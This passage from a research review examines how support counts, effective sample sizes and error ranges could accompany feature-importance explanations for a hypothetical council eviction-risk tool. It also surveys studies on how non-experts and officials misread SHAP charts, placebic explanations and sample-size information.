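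The method did little to help separate useful features from useless ones. In artificial data with 50 features, five of them useful, ordinary SHAP values ranked a randomly chosen useful feature above a useless one 82% of the time. Using the lower end of each range raised this to 83%, and an existing method that tests features on cases left out of training reached 85%.

### Rules that come with a count

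Some explanations already include a form of support count. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if the tenant has had a recent bereavement and owes more than two months' rent, the tool answers yes". Each rule has two measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of cases to which the rule applies. The council's rule fits 35 of 4,000 tenancies, so its coverage is 0.9%.
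- **Precision** is the share of those cases in which the model gives the same answer as it gave for the household. If the tool answers "yes" for 34 of the 35, precision is 97%.

Precision in this sense does not measure whether the model is right. If only 21 of the 35 tenancies ended in eviction, the tool's "yes" would be wrong for 13 or 14 of the 34, but the rule's precision would still be 97%. An officer could easily mistake that figure for the tool's accuracy, so the screen would also need to show that 21 of the 35 ended in eviction.

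To find a rule, the software starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time. It tests each candidate on sampled cases in which the conditions hold and everything else varies, until the samples show with enough confidence that precision exceeds a target, usually 95%. Among the rules that pass, it picks the one with the widest coverage. For text data, *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, because short rules tend to cover more cases. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules but still measures precision and coverage.

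Coverage is often low. Ribeiro and colleagues found averages from 1.1% to 28.6% across three datasets and three types of model. Rules become especially narrow when a prediction is close to the cut-off. A model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and explaining that prediction took a rule with nine conditions. The council's household, at 60%, might get a similar rule, from which an officer would learn little except that the case is borderline.

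Making clear which cases an explanation covered helped people see where it stopped applying. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's answers for new cases, or to reply "I don't know". On the income data, students who had seen one rule answered 43% of the cases and got all of those right. Students who had seen one list of feature weights answered 89% of the cases and got 68% of those right. On data about reoffending, about 98% of each group's answers were right, but the students with the rule answered far fewer cases.

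*Falling Rule Lists* (2014) presents a model made entirely of rules, ordered from highest to lowest risk, with the number of patients beside each. In its example on breast lumps, the third rule gives a 69% risk of cancer, based on 39 patients, and the fourth gives 63%, based on 153. A reader needs these counts to see that the data do not establish a higher risk for the third group than for the fourth, because the Wilson intervals, 54–81% and 56–71%, overlap substantially.

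### Models without leaves or rules

A regression model has no leaf whose cases can be counted, but an analyst can convert the standard error of its estimate into a number of cases. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the number of identical patients whose average outcome would give an equally certain estimate. For an estimate p with standard error SE, it is p(1 − p)/SE². If the council's 60% came from a regression with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the effective sample size would be 0.24/0.0025, or 96 tenancies. With a standard error of 10 points, it would be 24.

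In a dataset of 1,214 heart attack patients, 28 arrived in shock. In a linear model with age and shock as features, the effective sample size for the patients in shock was 25 to 28. Adding shock to a logistic regression slightly raised the effective sample size for most other patients and cut it sharply for those in shock. The model may have become more accurate for them, but it had far fewer cases for estimating their risk. Even in a dataset of 23,034 patients, 16 had an effective sample size below 30 in a model with 15 features.

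The measure assumes that the model is correct, and Thomassen and colleagues derived it only for linear, logistic and related regressions. It can also exceed the real number of cases when an estimate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points gives 9,900, more than twice the council's 4,000 tenancies, so the wording "based on 9,900 similar tenancies" would mislead an officer.

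For other models, an analyst can count neighbours. The analyst can find the 20 past tenancies most similar to the household and report how many ended in eviction. But the number of neighbours is then always 20, even if the nearest tenancy is nothing like the household, so the screen would also have to show how similar they are. Alternatively, the analyst can fix a distance and count the tenancies within it, which estimates how densely the training data cover that kind of household.

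Both options depend on a definition of distance. The council would have to decide whether £500 of arrears counts as much as one extra child, and a different choice would produce different neighbours. With many features, such as the 315 in Rotterdam's model, most people are far from everyone else. When Ribeiro and colleagues compared their rules with lists of feature weights, it was similarly unclear what distance should count as "close".

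A household can also have many neighbours with mixed outcomes. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) therefore combines two warning signs: the data do not represent the case, or the case lies in a region where the outcome is uncertain. Its weak measure gives a warning if either sign is present, and its strong measure only if both are. If a household had 200 close neighbours and half of them were evicted, only the weak measure would give a warning. In *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for data in tables, the size of the training set was only weakly related to accuracy. The benchmark recommends treating mixed outcomes among similar cases as a warning.

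### What a large count can hide

Suppose the council finds that 300 of 400 similar tenancies ended in eviction, with a Wilson interval of 71–79%. If every household appears four times because staff open a new record each year, there are only 75 evictions among 100 households, and the interval is 66–82%. Clustering within estates also reduces the effective count. If each estate contributes b households whose outcomes have a correlation of r, a standard approximation divides the count by 1 + (b − 1)r. With eight estates of 50 households and a correlation of only 0.05, the 400 tenancies provide about as much information as 116 independent ones.

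The records may also be old. Suppose 340 of the 400 tenancies ended before a change in the benefit rules, and only 30 of the 60 later ones ended in eviction. The rate under the current rules would then be about 50%, with an interval of 38–62%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for all 400. The estimate from all 400 would be more precise, but it would mostly reflect the old rules.

A large support count does not correct a biased outcome. In Rotterdam's training data, about half the people had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had chosen many of the people in the data through anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups.

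Even with perfect records, someone has to decide which tenancies are similar, which statisticians call the reference class problem. The council's household belongs to a group of 120 with a 40% eviction rate, a group of 35 with a 60% rate and a leaf of 4 with a 75% rate. A larger group gives a narrower interval but usually includes households less like the one on the screen.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much uncertainty remains when the training set is large. They trained 59,400 models at each of three sample sizes to estimate the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients, using synthetic data modelled on hospital records. When the models differed only in their training sample, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned an average of 22 percentage points with 400 training cases and 4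 points with 10,000. When the models also differed in type, in how doctors had measured the tumour and in which hospital supplied the data, the span was 39 points even with 10,000 cases. On average, 11% of those models would have led to a different decision from the majority, compared with 12% with 400 cases.

Barreñada and colleagues still consider such models useful, because a model can improve decisions on average even when its estimate for any one patient is uncertain. They suggest, as a starting point, withholding a prediction when the effective sample size is below 10. This threshold would catch only the worst cases, since 6 evictions among 10 tenancies still give a Wilson interval of 31–83%.

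## How do non-experts misread feature-importance charts?

Rank intervals and support counts help an officer only if she understands the chart they accompany. The council's staff might see a local chart for one household and a global chart that ranks the same five features across all tenancies. An officer can misread either chart even if every number on it is correct.

### Taking importance for cause

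An officer may misread "arrears history +16" as meaning that paying off the arrears would prevent the eviction. The bar doesn't show that arrears cause evictions, or even how the model's estimate would change if the arrears fell. Suppose the only thing the model uses about arrears is whether the tenant owes more than two months' rent. A tenant who cut her debt from five months' rent to three would get the same estimate as before, however long the arrears bar was.

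The mistake is tempting because people look to these charts to decide what to do. Jin and colleagues found that people shown a ranking of features were likely to use it to decide which features to act on first.

### Taking a global ranking for the reason in one case

Bereavement comes last in the council's global ranking, but it added 5 points for the household with the 60% estimate. An officer who had only the global chart might tell this tenant that the bereavement hardly counted. The officer also couldn't see whether a feature had raised or lowered the estimate, because the global averages have no plus or minus signs.

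An officer who has seen "+5" for bereavement on one tenant's chart may also assume that bereavement always adds 5 points, although the model may give it a different value for a tenant with no arrears.

### Taking a long bar for strong evidence

The length of a bar shows how far a feature moved the estimate. A bar of +16 looks the same whether it is based on 4 tenancies or 400, so readers may assume that a long bar is well supported. There is less direct evidence on this mistake than on the others, because the charts in the main comprehension experiments had no counts or error ranges.

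The closest evidence is a 2020 study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, in which Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use importance charts on census data with built-in problems. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions of high income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 expressed any doubt about the jump. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

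### Assuming that what the chart omits does not matter

Software often lists only the top few features. If the council's tool had 20 features and the screen showed five, the 15 hidden features could add 2 points each, for a total of 30, nearly twice as much as arrears history. Some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed still wanted to hide features below a cut-off so that users would have less to read.

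A feature can also look unimportant because the chart splits its importance with a near-duplicate. If the council recorded arrears both in pounds and in weeks of rent, the 16 points might become two bars of 8, each the same length as the bar for benefit change. Kaur and colleagues included education twice in their data, and only three of the 11 data scientists noticed the problem. A chart also can't include what the council never recorded, such as whether the tenant has relatives who could lend her money.

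### Are easy charts more misleading?

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether readers know what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in Britain four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from up to seven features. About four in five participants said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about "explicated" information, which the explanation contained. For the importance chart, this statement might be that glucose was the model's most important factor. The other was about "unspecified" information, which the explanation did not contain, such as whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The right answer to this second statement was "cannot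 infer", because the importance chart was global and had no plus or minus signs.

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Recognised what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of predictions for different values of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Statement of what would have changed the result | 53% | 39% |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% |

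The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so readers of the importance chart did worse than chance at recognising its limits. Those who got this question wrong were also more confident than those who got it right. People who did well on questions about what the explanations showed did not do significantly better on the other questions.

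The map and the statement of what would have changed the result mentioned two of the seven features but didn't show whether those two were the most influential. Xuan and colleagues found that readers tended to assume they were, which is the same mistake as ignoring what a chart omits.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are likely to misinterpret the explanations they understand easily. Their data only partly support this. Readers found the full model the hardest of the four to understand, but they were not significantly better at recognising its limits than the importance chart's. Each score also depends on a narrow set of statements. Someone who knows that obesity raises the risk of diabetes may have answered from general knowledge without misreading the chart. Council officers could easily do the same, because they have their own views about why tenants lose their homes.

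### Do elaborate charts beat plain bars?

SHAP software also offers more elaborate charts than a simple bar chart. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the previous one ended, so the council's plot would rise from the average of 30% to 46%, 54%, 59% and 62%, then drop to 60%. A force plot puts all the features on one horizontal line, with those that raise the estimate on one side and those that lower it on the other.

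Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared the three in two experiments with 546 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The charts explained a model's predictions of house prices in Boston from 12 features. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each:

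- Two questions asked which features contributed most.
- Four were about direction, such as which features had raised or lowered the predicted price.
- Three were about adding features together, such as the combined effect of two of them.

The regression for the first 267 participants implies roughly these scores for a typical reader:

| Questions | Bars | Waterfall | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contributors | 87% | 88% | 77% |
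| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding features together | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Waterfall plots show how the features add up, but people who saw one first did no better than those who saw a bar chart first. The waterfall had a small advantage only as the second chart, after participants had practised on another type. Participants did worst overall with force plots. In the second experiment, the researchers redesigned the waterfall and force plots, for example by making the waterfall run from top to bottom, but scores did not improve notably. The researchers tentatively recommend plain bar charts.

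Two unusually hard questions lowered the scores. One asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given value, and many people apparently overlooked the word "minimal". The comparison between charts changed little when both questions were left out.

In the other hard question, participants had to say what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased. The right answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of them expected a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices. If so, readers confuse what they believe about the world with what the model does, and none of the three charts prevented this.

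### The feeling of understanding

Readers may not notice these mistakes, because a chart can make them feel that they understand the model. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after having to explain them.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in 147 people, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants explored a table of loan requests in which colours showed the SHAP values behind each predicted risk of default. They then wrote down how the model worked, predicted its answers to eight new questions and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

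The 107 online participants' average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.8 when they first saw the SHAP values. On average, they got only 2.7 of the eight questions right, compared with 1.9 for random guessing. After they saw their results, the average rating fell to 3.6.

The fall in people's ratings of their own understanding is weaker evidence of an illusion than it looks, because almost anyone would lower their rating after getting most of a test wrong. In the original experiments, having to give an explanation was enough to lower the ratings. In this study, it lowered them significantly only among the 40 people who had a researcher present. The low test scores are more useful to the council. After studying explanations of single cases, people could predict the model's answers only slightly better than by guessing, although they had rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before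 the test.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation may reassure people even if it tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier to copy five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%.

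In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether empty explanations increase trust in a diet app. One group read empty explanations, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nine of the ten people in this group said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who read real explanations and two of the ten who read none. The groups were tiny, and all the participants had a background in IT.

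Other experiments from the same year suggest that bad explanations do not always build trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise reported trust in any condition, and they lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. The results likely differ because readers see a nonsensical explanation as a fault but find nothing to object to in an empty sentence.

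The best test of empty explanations so far measured learning as well as opinion. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for hypothetical people to start claiming their state pension. During practice, one group read useful explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another read empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third read none.

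In a later test without explanations, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But people who read empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who read none, so the photocopier effect only partly carried over. If the council asked officers only whether they liked the explanations, it might miss that a line such as "this estimate reflects the tenant's circumstances" had taught them nothing.

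### Does statistical training protect a reader?

Even people with machine-learning experience can misread feature-importance charts. In a survey of 197 such people, Kaur and colleagues gave some participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as participants with correct charts did. Few in either group mentioned any suspicion. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

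In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants with more general education were slightly better at recognising what information the explanations left out. With each step up a five-level scale, from no high school diploma to a graduate degree, participants correctly answered an average of 0.17 more of the four questions about missing information. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics understood more of what the explanations showed, but neither that background nor knowledge of machine learning significantly helped participants recognise what was missing.

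*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that people new to AI gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied with them without good reason. Collaris and colleagues, however, found that people who reported more knowledge of AI thought the charts were more informative but scored slightly lower. Participants rated their own knowledge, which may partly explain the result.

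These comparisons are between people who already differed in education and experience, so they cannot show what a training course would do for council officers. A short tutorial is probably not enough. Everyone in Kaur and colleagues' survey had access to one, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

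## Do public officials use sample sizes and error ranges when they see them?

Adding counts and error ranges to an importance chart helps only if officials use them. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which officials read research findings, such as the effect of a school meals programme, rather than explanations of a model's predictions.

An official who reads that a programme raised school enrolment by 4 points has to decide how far to believe a number that could rest on 50 pupils or 5,000, and a housing officer who reads "Recent bereavement +5" has the same problem. But the officials in the experiments had time to study a few choices, most of them invented, while a housing officer has a full caseload. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how officials understand these numbers than to how often they would use them at work.

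### How much should a precise result change someone's mind?

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested 400 people they met mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level staff in government. Another 40% worked for aid agencies and development banks, and 39% were researchers.

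Participants considered a hypothetical programme of cash payments or school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They used sliders to spread probability over the possible effects on enrolment, from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 10. They then saw the results of two studies, one above their best guess and one below it. Some participants saw each result with a confidence interval of 2 points either side, some with 3 points, and some with no interval. Finally, they set the sliders again.

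The change in a person's estimate shows how much weight, k, they gave the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

Vivalt and Coville compared participants with a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The weight a person gives the study, k, ranges from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who adopts its result. A Bayesian's k is V/(V + S), where V is the variance of the person's own belief before seeing the study and S is the variance of the study's error.

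Suppose an official expects a rise of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and one study finds a rise of 4. If the study's interval extends 2 points either side, k, the weight given to the study's finding, should be 0.49 and the new estimate 3.0. If the interval extends 3 points either side, k should be 0.30 and the new estimate 2.6. An official who ignored the intervals would reach the same estimate in both cases.

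Participants gave the studies less weight when the intervals were wide, but the reduction was about 0.12 smaller than a Bayesian's would have been. This result is fragile. It excludes answers with k below 0 or above 1, which were almost half of the total. When Vivalt and Coville allowed values from −0.5 to 1.5, the gap shrank to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is firmer for about 1,000 online workers who did the same task, because the gap was significant in all three versions of the analysis. Policymakers, agency staff and researchers did not differ significantly.

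To see what such a bias would do over time, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant reading six new studies. The participant's 95% credible interval, the range they think has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, would end up 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than a Bayesian's 3.2 points. The participant would also expect a slightly larger effect than the Bayesian, 4.5 points instead of 4.1, because people gave more weight to good news than to bad.

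### Does showing uncertainty cost support?

An agency might worry that people will trust a source less if it admits uncertainty. Another part of Vivalt and Coville's experiment offers indirect evidence on this. They showed 308 participants real results and asked them to divide funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Widening the intervals around the cash transfer results from 2 to 5 points either side cut that programme's share by 8.4 percentage points, from an average of about 36%, and raised the share for further research by 5.7 points.

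So participants noticed the intervals, and many reacted sensibly by paying to find out more. Vivalt and Coville didn't ask whether participants also trusted the researchers less. The result suggests only that a wide interval makes people less willing to act on a finding, as it should.

### Are counts easier to use than intervals?

In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville gave 877 online workers 100 tokens each and asked how many they would pay to see another study's results before making a final guess about a programme's effect. A good guess earned a bonus, so a more precise study was worth more. The researchers described the same seven levels of precision in different ways, including as confidence intervals and sample sizes.

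| How participants learned the precision | Offer for the most precise study | Offer for the least precise study | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 5.0 |
| Sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens | 11.3 |
| What a Bayesian would offer | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 34.9 |

People responded about twice as strongly to sample sizes as to the equivalent intervals, but still only a third as strongly as they should have. They also offered more for a study reported with a 99% interval than for an equally precise one reported with a 95% interval, perhaps because "99%" sounded better.

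None of these participants took part as officials, and they were unusually careful. Vivalt and Coville required them to pass at least 15 of 16 attention checks, and 90% of workers failed the screening. Even so, the result is a reason for the council to print "3 of 4 similar tenancies" as well as "30–95%". Many officers would probably still treat 3 of 4 as stronger evidence than it is.

### A large effect matters more than a large sample

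*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,713 employees of US cities and counties, most of them frontline staff or lower-level managers. Some recommended programmes for reducing evictions in a fictional city, and others chose programmes on public safety or staff burnout. Each person saw four tables, each comparing two programmes on 15 points, including the result, sample size, cost and political context. The researchers varied these details at random to measure how much each one affected the recommendations.

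| Change in what officials saw | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political context | +8.9 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

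The 3.2-point effect of sample size is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. A large sample makes both good and harmful results more convincing. Spohn and colleagues combined each sample size with good, neutral and harmful results, so even readers who used sample size correctly might have shown only a small average preference for large samples.

A better test is whether a large effect persuaded officials more when the sample was also large. Spohn and colleagues report that the weight officials gave to effect size did not depend on the evaluation method or on any other detail in the table. A large fall in evictions among 20 renters was therefore about as persuasive as the same fall among 5,000. At the fictional city's eviction rate of 6%, only about one in a group of 20 renters would be evicted, so chance in a single household could make an ineffective programme appear to have a large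 effect.

Officials also rated the programmes' evidence, and the researchers found what they call a halo effect. Officials rated programmes with large effects higher than those with no effect, by 0.33 standard deviations for internal validity (how well a study supports its own conclusion) and 0.17 standard deviations for external validity (how well the result would apply elsewhere). The researchers had assigned the study details at random, so programmes with large effects did not have better studies behind them. Officials seem to have assumed that an impressive result came from good research.

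The halo effect is the closest experimental support for the idea that people read a long bar as strong evidence. If the effect also applies to model explanations, a low support count printed next to the bar may not change an official's mind.

Wording also mattered more than sample size. Officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect if the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. For example, a fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5% can be described as a drop of 25% or of 1.5 percentage points.

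Only 0.7% of the people the researchers sampled responded, and respondents were more educated than local government staff in general. This seems unlikely to have made them less interested in sample sizes than their colleagues.

### Why did other officials prefer larger studies?

Two earlier experiments seem to contradict these results. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked 2,079 officials in US state and local education agencies to choose between pairs of studies on charter schools. Compared with a sample of 500 students, a sample of 2,000 made officials 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study, and a sample of 15,000 made them 16.4 points more likely. As in the later survey, the officials barely distinguished between experiments and weaker designs.

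*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. The officials offered about 9% more tickets for two large studies than for two small ones. When the researchers asked a subset of officials for their reasons, 59% of those who preferred large studies mentioned statistical precision.

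The tasks differed in ways that could explain much of the conflict.

| | Nakajima | Hjort and colleagues | Spohn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details shown about each study | 6 | 2 (place and sample size) | 15 |
| Could officials see the result? | No | Only after making an offer | Yes |
| What officials decided | Which study is more useful | What to pay for the result, then what effect to expect | Which programme to recommend |
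| Effect of a larger sample | Up to +16.4 points | 9% higher offers and more weight on the result | +3.2 points |

The Brazilian officials still gave large studies more weight after seeing the results. On average, they moved 46% of the way from their own estimate towards the result of a large study, compared with 33% for a small one. So having no result to look at may be part of why officials attend to sample size, but it can't be the whole explanation. Table length may also matter, but in pilots Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 details and tables with more than 20.

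The question that officials had to answer probably matters more. Sample size is an obvious clue for someone judging which study is more useful, but someone choosing a programme can go straight to the result and has to take an extra step to ask how far to believe it. Using the council's screen is more like choosing a programme, because officers use it to decide whether a household needs help. They would probably pay less attention to a support count there than if they were asked to judge the count itself.

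The experiments also conflict less than they appear to, because the Brazilian officials paid too little attention to sample size as well. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio of the weight a Bayesian puts on a study to the weight they put on earlier beliefs should grow in proportion to the sample. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. A national US study was 37.9 times as large as one from Michigan, and the ratio was 5.4 times as high. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little.

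### Misreading error bars

An error bar, the line marking a range around a point on a chart, may have even less influence than a count. In *Statistically lay decision makers ignore error bars in two-point comparisons*, Scown, Bartlett and McCarley (2014) asked people without statistical training whether two average product ratings on a chart were different or about the same. The size of the error bars had no detectable influence on their answers, and they were far too ready to say "different". They would have done better with the crude rule that two ratings differ only if their bars don't overlap.

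On the council's global chart, benefit change averages 2.8 points and household size 2.4, but there isn't enough data to tell which is really larger. Officers who read charts as these participants did would conclude that benefit change matters more, even if the council added error bars.

Experts have trouble with error bars too. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, by Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, cites a study in which researchers and graduate students accepted, on average, more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals. Error bars can also show different quantities. In a review of one scientific journal's articles from 2012, 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and only one showed a 95% confidence interval.

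### Taking the range of an average for the range of individuals

Readers who pay attention to an interval can still misunderstand what it covers. Hofman and colleagues asked 2,351 online participants to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and participants could rent a special one that averages 104. Individual slides vary widely (the standard deviation is 15.3 metres), so the special boulder wins only 57% of the time.

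Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the researchers knew each average. With 1,000 slides per boulder, these intervals extended only about 1 metre either side of the average and did not overlap. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show how far a boulder is likely to travel in a single slide. These ran from about 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder and from 74 to 134 for the special one, so they overlapped almost completely.

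The special boulder raises the chance of winning 250 Ice Dollars by 7 percentage points, so a player who cared only about average winnings should pay up to 17.5 Ice Dollars for it. People who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more than those who saw prediction intervals, and they overestimated the boulder's advantage. In a second experiment, they also underestimated how much single slides vary. Redrawing the confidence intervals on the wider scale of the prediction intervals reduced these errors but did not remove them.

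An officer could make the same mistake with the 400 similar tenancies, 300 of which ended in eviction. The 71–79% interval describes the eviction rate in the whole group, and this household's own risk could fall outside it. More records would narrow the interval without making any single tenant's future easier to predict.

### Can training or a decision aid help?

Sample-size neglect is the tendency to underestimate how much more small samples vary than large ones. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average height of 10 randomly chosen men has a standard error of 3.2 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for 60 men. Most people know that the average should be about the same in both groups, but they don't expect it to vary so much more in the smaller group.

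In *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) tried to correct excessive trust in small samples among 100 people who had studied science or social science at university. In a training game, participants watched data build up from 10 to 320 points per group and won money for judging correctly whether two groups came from populations with different averages. They improved with practice, and 38% said they had learned to wait for more data.

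The improvement didn't carry over to a quiz on sample size. Before training, 20% of participants got none of the six questions right, and only two people got more than four right. With four possible answers per question, about 18% of people would score zero by guessing, so many participants may have had no reliable intuition about sample size. Participants' scores were no better after the game, even among those who had learned most from it. Bishop and colleagues suggest combining such exercises with explicit instruction. If a council trained officers only on example households, the officers might similarly get better at the examples without learning to distrust small counts elsewhere.

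A short explanation next to the number may work better. In another part of the survey, Nakajima gave education officials the researchers' estimate of how much urban charter schools raise test scores, and gave some of them a plain account of how the researchers had reached it as well. The effect on officials' beliefs was large and still present six weeks later only among those who had read the account. This shows that an explanation can make a number more persuasive, but not that it helps people tell strong evidence from weak.

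Decision aids handle part of the analysis, so officials don't need to be taught statistics. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) recruited senior staff from 22 US government agencies and asked them for the highest cost at which they would support each of six hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted and what kind of outcome they changed.

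Without help, officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the value they placed on it by only about 26%. Showing two programmes side by side increased the elasticity by 0.26, so that doubling the impact raised the value by about 50%. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected increased the elasticity by 0.20. The calculator gave officials no new information, since they could have worked out the figure themselves.

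Toma and Bell tested how sensitive officials are to a programme's impact, not to the precision of the evidence. Showing programmes side by side is unlikely to be enough to make officials consider precision, because Spohn and colleagues did this and sample size still made little difference. The calculator is more promising. The council's equivalent would work out what a count implies for the decision, for example that 4 tenancies, 3 of which ended in eviction, are too few to show whether the true rate is above the tool's 50% cut-off.

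## Do explanations bring reliance into line with model accuracy?

Most experiments have found that explanations do not widen the gap between how often staff accept a model's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Designers often add explanations in the hope that readers will notice when a model's reasons are bad. For example, if the council's screen shows that a "yes" is mainly due to arrears, an officer who knows that the tenant's benefit payment was merely late could reject that answer and still accept answers whose reasons looked sound.

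### Confidence scores against SHAP charts

A screen could give a simpler warning by showing the model's confidence, which is its estimated probability that its prediction is correct. For the household with the 60% estimate, the tool predicts "yes" with 60% confidence. For a tenant with a 10% estimate, it predicts "no" with 90% confidence.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing people a model's confidence or an explanation helps them judge when to trust it. In the first experiment, 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000. They saw eight facts about each person, gave their own answer and then decided whether to use the model's instead. The model was right 75% of the time, and the participants were right 65%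 of the time on their own.

Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of 10 it would be right about similar people. They used the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants who saw no confidence score used the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The score therefore helped participants calibrate their trust, but it didn't make their final decisions more accurate.

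Overruling a model when its confidence is low helps only if the person is more accurate on the same cases. Suppose the council's tool has 60% confidence in each of 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. An officer who would be right in 55 would lose five correct decisions by deciding the cases herself, while one who would be right in 70 would gain ten. Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so they had nothing to gain from knowing when its confidence was low.

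In the second experiment, nine people saw a SHAP chart instead of a confidence score. They used the model's answer about equally often at all confidence levels, as did people who saw only the prediction. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but Zhang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A reader could add up the bars and see that a case was close, but many people probably just check whether the longest bar makes sense, and it usually does, whether or not the model is confident.

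The council's screen could show arrears history adding 16 points both for a household with an estimate of 51% and for one with an estimate of 85%. An officer who checked only whether arrears were a sensible reason would find both estimates equally convincing.

### Extra detail can hide an error

Showing people more of a model's workings can make its mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom or square foot. Others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price. The formula used either two or eight features, but the predictions were the same for everyone.

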